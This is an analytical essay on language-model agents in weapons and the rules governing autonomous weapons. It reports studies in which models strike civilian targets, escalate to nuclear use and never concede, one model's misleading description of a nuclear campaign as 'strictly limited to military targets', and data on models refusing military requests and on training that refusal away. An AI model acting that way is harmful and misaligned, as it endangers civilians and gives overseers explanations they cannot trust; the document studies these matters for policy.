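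A general-purpose AI agent can interpret an order, work out what counts as a target, take account of its surroundings, plan several steps, give reasons for its choices and refuse the task. A mine or a homing missile can do none of these things in any ordinary sense.

### One order, four systems

Suppose an enemy unit holds a ridge reached by a single road. A commander orders, "Stop the vehicles resupplying that position."

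A soldier ordered to stop vehicles resupplying the enemy, and given anti-vehicle mines to do it, chooses a road and buries the mines in it. From then on, any vehicle that uses that road and is heavy enough to set off the fuse is treated as a resupply vehicle. That includes tractors and ambulances as well as lorries full of shells. Engineers chose the trigger weight and the soldier chose the road before any vehicle arrived.

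Phalanx can't carry out the order. Its target profile describes fast objects closing on a ship, which no lorry matches, and its crew can't set it to look for something else.

The operator of a drone with a trained classifier can choose "truck" from the software's list and send the drone to the right map square, but the people who trained the software decided what counts as a truck. They gave it no category for resupplying, so an operator who wants to stop supplies reaching a ridge targets trucks near it instead. The software may classify a baker's van as a truck, and the drone may then strike it unless a person checks the camera image first.

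The language-model agent can take the order as worded, but then has to settle what the commander left out. It must decide whether the order covers every vehicle heading for the ridge or only those that unload there, and whether wrecking a bridge on the road would be enough. The law protects an ambulance that brings medicine and takes away the wounded, but a villager's car carrying water to the soldiers is harder to classify. The agent might watch the road for an hour, see which vehicles unload, and send a drone after the next one, sparing a tractor that turns off towards a farm. It might also decide that the best target is a fuel depot ten miles away, which the commander may never have considered.

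| System | What a human turns the order into | What counts as a target | Who or what settles this, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | A place to bury mines | Anything heavy enough on the road | Engineers and the soldier, before any vehicle comes |
| Phalanx | Nothing | Fast objects closing on the ship | Mostly engineers, at the design stage |
| Drone with a trained classifier | A category and a map square | Anything there that looks enough like a truck | Engineers and the operator, before launch |
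| Language-model agent | Nothing further; the order goes in as words | Whatever the model takes "resupplying" to cover | The model, during the mission |

### A target profile that nobody wrote

In the first three rows, humans picked the type of target, even if no human picked the individual one. Even Harpy's operator specifies which radio frequencies to search for. Someone who gives an order to a language-model agent may specify only a purpose and leave the model to work out both the type of target and the particular vehicle. This difference is the best candidate for a real break with earlier weapons.

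Someone who thinks the agent is still a tool can reply that the order is a setting like any other, with far more possible values. A commander who wants to leave less open can write a more detailed order, such as to attack only military trucks that have unloaded at the ridge, never attack an ambulance, and stop at four o'clock. Engineers can also restrict the agent's tools so that it can attack only objects on an approved list. And people can check the agent's plan before it acts. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that Fury submits its mission plan for approval before carrying it out. An officer who approves a plan that names its targets has in effect set the target profile.

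That is a good answer as long as the plan stays the same. But Fury adjusts its plan as the mission proceeds, so the officer may have approved only the first version. Longer orders also require interpretation, such as deciding whether a pickup with two soldiers in the back is a "military truck". The user of an ordinary dial knows what each position does, but the effect of a sentence depends on how the model interprets it. People can find that out only by testing, which has limits for learned systems.

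Commanders routinely delegate this much, as when one sends a sergeant to stop the vehicles. But the agent, unlike the sergeant, has no duties under the laws of war and cannot be tried or punished, so whoever gives it an open-ended order is also responsible for how it interprets that order. An order that states only a purpose is not a bounded delegation, because it does not limit the type of target.

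### How well models choose targets

The danger of such an order depends partly on how well models judge targets. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each conflict, a single model played six imaginary countries, and each country could take three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 possible actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on airbases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps.

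LLaMA attacked at least one purely civilian target in 66.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 percent. Across the models, expected civilian deaths per strike, not counting strikes on purely military targets, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Each simulation allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions. LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was about 1.4 percent of that maximum, and Gemini's average of 0.90 was about 0.4 percent. Although any one decision rarely led to an attack on civilians, such an attack was quite likely over a whole conflict. However, the models had to choose from a menu that listed a hospital as a target, and Drinkall treats the casualty figures only as rough indicators for comparing models.

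*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real fighting since 1945, with the names removed. Some scenarios involved human shields or a military target next to a protected building. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models voted on whether each answer met them. The table shows how often a model's recommendation was lawful where a legal rule restricted the choice, and how often the model refused to answer.

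| Model | Lawful recommendations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model recommended something unlawful at about one in twelve of these points. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. Models that mentioned the relevant rules more often also broke them less often, so Li and colleagues think the main problem is failing to notice that a rule applies.

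The three small models at the bottom of the table ran on a gaming laptop and took roughly 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Small models matter because a drone whose radio link is jammed can't reach a large model in a data centre. Compressing the three models made them faster but reduced the share of Llama-3.2-3B's recommendations that were lawful from 31 percent to 7.5 percent.

The scores call for some caution because the three models that served as judges were also being tested, so each helped mark its own answers. It is also hard to say whether 92 percent is a good score without knowing how human officers would do on the same scenarios.

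Models look much better when asked about the rules directly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly limits it. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage and that the unit must take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which an agent in the field would have to do.

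Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models, which may well do better. But the tests show that knowing the law and applying it in a confused situation are different skills, so an army can't assume that a model that knows the law will also apply it well.

### Explaining a machine by its reasons

The second candidate for a break comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He calls something an intentional system if people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it acts rationally on them. Treating it this way is called taking the intentional stance. His example in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took an out-of-the-way pawn, a move its own designer would not have dared to make. The natural explanation is that Deep Blue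 wanted the pawn and had worked out that it had time to take it.

Sparrow draws on this idea when he expects people to talk about a weapon's reasons. Language-model agents seem to fit this description better than any earlier machine because they can write down their reasons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession or surrendering.

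A model's moves in a game may be a poor guide to what it would do with real weapons, because nobody dies in a game. But the artificial setting probably does not fully explain the models' aggression. Payne cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China.

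Payne describes the models as bluffing, building trust and reading their rivals, and it would be hard to summarize the games without such language. It is less clear how well these descriptions predict what a model will do. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 abandoned that restraint. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. Still, a commander who knew GPT-5.2 only from games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it would act in games with one.

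The obvious objection to this criterion is that people take the intentional stance towards very simple things. A sailor might say that a homing torpedo was "after" the ship and "thought" a decoy was a propeller. If talk of reasons were enough to stop something being a tool, Deep Blue, which only played chess, would not have been one. Dennett himself asks whether such "skeletal" beliefs and desires are enough for criminal intent, and answers "Not quite". Under this criterion, the torpedo and the language model differ by degree, with no obvious place to draw a line between them.

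Written reasons can still be useful. If an agent's explanation shows that it mistook an ambulance for a supply truck, an officer can cancel the strike. A classifier score alone would not reveal the mistake. But the explanation may not reflect what produced the choice, and it can be misleading. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an option called an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets".

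### Refusal

Language models sometimes decline a task because of what it involves, whereas a rifle that jams does so regardless of its target. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and their ability to do so is one reason people don't regard them as weapons. One might therefore think that a system that can refuse is also more than a weapon.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse military requests. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might treat as unsafe. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1 percent. Because the veterans looked for questions likely to provoke refusals, the rates for everyday military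 requests are probably much lower. Johns and colleagues found few refusals on their textbook questions, although words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. They argue that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question, because a soldier who needs to recognize a terrorist tactic could die if the model refuses to discuss dangerous topics.

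Li and colleagues claim that refusing has nothing to do with obeying the law. Their figures don't quite support this, since the three small models refused least and also broke the law most. The subjects that the models refused are better evidence for the claim. The three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence and the legal problems were similar. A conscientious soldier would not make that distinction, so the pattern looks more like the result of companies training their models to avoid certain topics.

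After EdgeRunner modified one of its own models, the refusal rate on the veterans' questions fell from 96.7 to 29.0 percent, which supports the view that refusal is one more setting. Armies can wear down a soldier's conscience too, but the soldier can object while they do it. Older weapons, such as Captor, are also designed not to attack under conditions that someone chose in advance. A language model's refusal resembles a safety catch that responds to what an order means, but only because people trained the model to refuse that way.

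A good safety catch of this kind would still be valuable. A mine or a shell would do nothing to prevent an attack that an officer ordered on a hospital, while a well-trained model might decline to carry it out. The same training could make a model refuse to help a crew under attack. Attacking the hospital and refusing to help the crew are both errors that can cost lives, and testers can measure both without deciding whether the model has anything like a conscience.

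### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 refusal became the subject of a court case. The American company Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted that mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons stay off-limits.

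Anthropic objected to the weapons because it held that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without supervision. Unreliability would not make such weapons evil in themselves, and a sufficiently reliable model would meet the objection.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, argued the opposite, using the example of missile defence, where a human may be too slow to approve each shot. Phalanx shows that he is right about the need for speed, but it relies on written rules about a target's speed and course, whereas the small models that Li and colleagues tested took about half a minute over each decision. His example therefore supports autonomy more than it supports the use of language models. A language model might still help to plan a defence against a large attack, and Anthropic's restriction could then get in the way if "fully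 autonomous" includes a system that a crew can stop.

Horowitz thinks language models are not ready to run weapons, but he doesn't regard autonomy in weapons as new. These views are compatible because a weapon can be autonomous without a language model.

On 27 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

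The company won in California in August. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, replied that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over its lawful military uses.

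In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the reasoning. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that weighing the competing risks was a job for the president and the secretary. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation.

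Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November.

On this reasoning, a refusal by Claude is a form of influence by Anthropic, much like a clause in the contract. That fits the view that the model is a tool, since the judges focused on its makers rather than on the model itself. But a general-purpose model is an unusual tool, because its maker influences how it interprets every order, including those it obeys. A mine's manufacturer decides how the fuse works but has no say in how a soldier's orders are understood. In the resupply example, the supplier's training would help determine whether the villager's car counts as a target.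 An army has good reason to want to know whose judgement it is relying on, and to worry if the supplier disagrees with it about the war. A supplier also has good reason to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic as a supplier. That conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's own, which was that the models are too unreliable to be allowed to attack people unsupervised.

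### Crootof on the weapon analogy

Some people think that whether these systems are tools or agents is the wrong question. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) considers comparing autonomous weapon systems to weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat. She argues that each comparison misrepresents features that matter in law.

In a shorter version for Just Security, she writes that animals may be the closest match. Her example is the dogs that armies trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Such a dog acts independently, and training can change what it does. But nobody can teach it the laws of war, and it can't form a criminal intention or be held responsible for a war crime. The comparison has little practical use because hardly any written law covers animal combatants. It also fits less well now that a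 language model can score 95 percent on questions about the laws of war, although the model, like the dog, can't be held responsible for breaking them.

Crootof also objects that all four comparisons suggest a single physical object. An agent might consist of a model in a data centre, a ground vehicle and a dozen drones, and it is unclear which of these is "the weapon". She concludes that stretching old rules to cover such systems will not work and that states need new law to supplement them.

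Schmitt and Thurnher would disagree with Crootof, since they think the existing laws of war can deal with autonomous weapons. But even if Crootof is right that these systems need special rules, we can still call them weapons, since mines needed special rules too.

Her complaint about single objects is harder to answer. The same language model could plan food deliveries in the morning and choose targets in the afternoon. It becomes part of a weapon only when someone connects it to one, so any judgment has to cover the whole arrangement of model, drones and permitted orders. A lawyer reviewing that arrangement would have to review it again each time the supplier changed the model, even if the drones stayed the same.

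## Which features current and proposed rules treat as decisive

Most rule-makers use machine target selection to define which weapons their rules cover, but hardly any treat it as enough for a ban. They also consider other features, such as whether the weapon attacks people, but disagree about which ones matter.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's broad definition of autonomous weapons covers mines, Harpy, Phalanx in automatic mode and the systems that some tanks carry to shoot down incoming rockets. Banning everything it covers would take away guns that protect sailors from missiles. In 2021 the ICRC instead recommended that states ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the rest.

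The "ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems" calls a weapon unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Unpredictability is mainly a legal problem, because a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will attack can't direct it at a military objective or compare the likely harm to civilians with the military advantage. Using such a weapon would therefore be indiscriminate.

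This test concerns a weapon's effects, not how its software works, so a drone with an opaque classifier might pass the test if it were used over a desert where the only vehicles are tanks. A program written entirely by hand might fail the test if it had so many interacting rules that nobody could foresee the result. Learned systems are nevertheless more likely to fail it, because their mistakes are harder to explain. The recommendation doesn't specify how much explanation is enough, and a government that wanted to keep its drones could choose a low standard.

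The ICRC gives a legal and an ethical reason for the ban on targeting people. The legal reason is that a soldier who surrenders is protected immediately, and a weapon using a target profile based on shape or heat can hardly detect that change. The ethical reason is the objection based on human dignity.

The legal reason fits the ICRC's proposal better than dignity does. An autonomous weapon that attacks a tank also kills a crew whom nobody picked out, yet the ICRC would only limit such weapons, not ban them. If dignity were decisive, the crew would need the same protection as soldiers on foot. But a tank is nearly always a military objective and a person on foot often isn't, so treating them differently makes sense as a way to prevent unlawful attacks. The proposed ban on targeting people is broader than that purpose requires, since it would also forbid a robot's brief attack on a trench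 known to hold only enemy soldiers. The Ottawa Treaty is similarly broad and bans even mines that expire within hours.

The ICRC suggests a combination of limits for all other autonomous weapons:

- **Target:** for example, only objects that are military by nature.
- **Area, time and scale:** tight enough for a person to judge a specific attack.
- **Situation:** for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
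- **Supervision:** people must be able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

Phalanx nearly meets all of these requirements when it fires at missiles on the open sea. Harpy could meet the limits on target, area and situation over an empty desert, but it would meet the requirement for supervision only if its operators could call it off. An anti-vehicle mine would fall well short of almost all the requirements.

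### Senior review in the United States

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, bans no class of them but requires approval from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

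Some weapons that select their own targets are exempt from this review. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks too urgent or too numerous to handle one by one. These weapons may select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. Phalanx is the clearest example. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt.

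The exemption combines several of the features that have made people comfortable with ships' guns: defence, supervision, urgency and inanimate targets. But it also covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and for these the directive does not mention urgency. The argument that a gun must fire before a human can think is much weaker when nobody is aboard the vehicle or vessel it protects.

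An American version of Harpy would need senior review because it searches for radars and doesn't defend anything nearby. So would a robot sentry that selected people as targets, even if an operator supervised it. The Pentagon therefore distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects, as the ICRC does, but it requires senior review of weapons that target people instead of banning them. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strict those reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

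Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by deciding carefully where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets, even though that commander would usually be described as out of the loop.

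### How the directive treats learned software

The main exemption depends on what the weapon does and how it is supervised, so it would cover a ship's gun whether it uses a trained classifier or written rules. But learning matters elsewhere in the directive, because an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Substantial changes to its missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures also require a new review.

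If the Pentagon approves a drone that recognizes tanks, retraining it on pictures of the same tanks in snow might not require another review, but adding trucks to its list of targets probably would. The need for review depends largely on what counts as a substantial difference. In a war like Ukraine's, where units may change their software every few months, a strict reading could keep a weapon permanently under review, while a loose one could let it become very different from what the officials approved.

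AI in weapons must also follow five principles that the department adopted in 2020. Among other things, staff must be able to understand and audit the technology, and to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. AI capabilities must also have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses.

That requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Testers can check whether a model recognizes tanks, but they can't check everything a commander might ask it to do. The department could approve the model for a narrow use, such as finding radars in a certain region, and test it for that use. An order that states only a purpose, such as stopping supplies from reaching a ridge, would be much harder to reconcile with the principle. The principle also applies to narrow AI, but it is the closest the directive comes to treating generality as a problem.

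### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so any changes are still unknown outside the government.

The memorandum orders agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to bring in the newest models quickly from several suppliers, which gives some idea of the direction. It doesn't mention the senior review or its exemptions, but these orders may be hard to reconcile with a new review whenever the algorithms change substantially. The directive is also to be reviewed every year from now on, to keep up with AI.

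Another part of the policy requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the worry behind the Anthropic case that a supplier's judgement could shape how a model carries out orders. It gives the government more say over changes to a model but doesn't make it easier to predict how the model will interpret an order. The memorandum also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, and leaves commanders responsible for lawful use.

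Outside experts disagree about how much to change the current rules. Just Security argues for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both drones and the software that commands them. Its researchers point out that such software already meets the existing test, which is whether a system can select and engage targets without an operator, but that people still apply the test to the drone rather than the software.

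That correction is sensible because when a language model directs a group of drones, reviewing only the drones would miss the part that picks the targets. But CSIS would also include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, this could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, so the narrower wording about selecting and engaging targets is better.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress is considering its own rules. It also describes a Pentagon order that made suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

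### What the experts agreed in Geneva

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September, the group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a report that includes a definition, at least as a working description.

The December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The description does not mention air defence or mines, so whether it covers them depends on how one reads it.

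Phalanx in automatic mode easily fits the description, since its crew has specified only a class of targets. Patriot would probably fit it even when its crew approves every shot, because the description depends on what a system can do.

Mines are harder to classify because a pressure plate identifies its victim only in a minimal sense. Their classification is less important than it may seem, since the same convention already has a protocol on mines.

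A weapon can fit the description and still be lawful. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, lists what else the experts agreed. Existing humanitarian law applies, and there must be control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with it. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The experts' text also covers reducing risk throughout a weapon's life and responsibility for what the weapon does.

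The agreed text relies mainly on control and understanding, as the ICRC does, but omits the bans the ICRC proposes. Its requirements may also be weaker than they sound. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't mean constant direct control. If other governments read the phrase that way, an army could meet the requirement with much the same supervision that failed to prevent the Patriot shootings in 2003.

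Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but notes record support for negotiating binding rules. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties.

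### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations toward a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed the plan early in the week.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that by Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Supporters then dropped the promise of a protocol and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and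 restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Both were removed, and on 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Work is to continue until 2028, and whether the instrument will be binding is still undecided.

Russia had said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that there are no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or bans. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

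The American position is less clear, because neither Løvold's account nor the one from ABC News quotes an American delegate. Løvold says the United States weakened the text alongside Russia in both September and November, and thinks both countries got what they wanted. China had said it supported developing rules within the convention by consensus.

Austria had warned that more open-ended discussion would resolve nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be viewed less favorably.

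The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners' anger suggests. The convention works by consensus, so any state could have blocked the final agreement even under the stronger text. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because those words would have committed governments to discussing which weapons to ban and which to limit, much as the ICRC proposes. Supporters of a treaty could now leave the consensus talks, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1996, but Russia and the United States could again refuse to join.

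### Where learning and generality come in

The table compares the main approaches. It includes the Ottawa Treaty because it is the strictest rule already in force for any of these weapons.

| Approach | What brings a weapon under the rules | What leads to a ban or special limits | Does it depend on the system being learned or general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Treaty | It is a mine designed for a person to set off | The same feature leads to a ban | No |
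| ICRC proposal | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Ban if unpredictable or aimed at people; otherwise limits on target, area, time, situation and supervision | Not directly, but learned systems are more likely to count as unpredictable |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | It has autonomous or semi-autonomous functions; mines are excluded | Senior review of autonomous weapons, except certain supervised defences and non-lethal systems | Partly: AI has extra duties, and large changes to algorithms need a new review |
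| Geneva experts' text (2026) | It identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention | No new ban; control, human judgment and an understanding of its effects | Not directly |
| CSIS proposal | As in the directive, but including software that commands weapons | The directive's review | No, though it would bring in general-purpose agents that select targets |

None of these approaches makes learning or generality a reason for a ban. There is a good case for leaving them out, because a rule written for today's neural networks could soon be out of date, and the Geneva chair wanted a description that would "withstand the test of time". Such a rule could also fail to cover a dangerous weapon that follows hand-written instructions.

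The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would already rule out much of what is troubling about a general-purpose agent. A commander who told one to stop the vehicles supplying a ridge, without saying which kinds of vehicle, would break that limit whatever sort of software interpreted the order.

These rules do much less about AI that picks targets for humans to approve. SIPRI (2025) warns that governments may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. An army could have a language model draw up a list of targets and an officer approve each one after a glance. That would avoid the Pentagon's senior review and probably the ICRC's proposed bans. The Ottawa Treaty similarly permits a soldier to fire a Claymore mine every time a tripwire lights a lamp.
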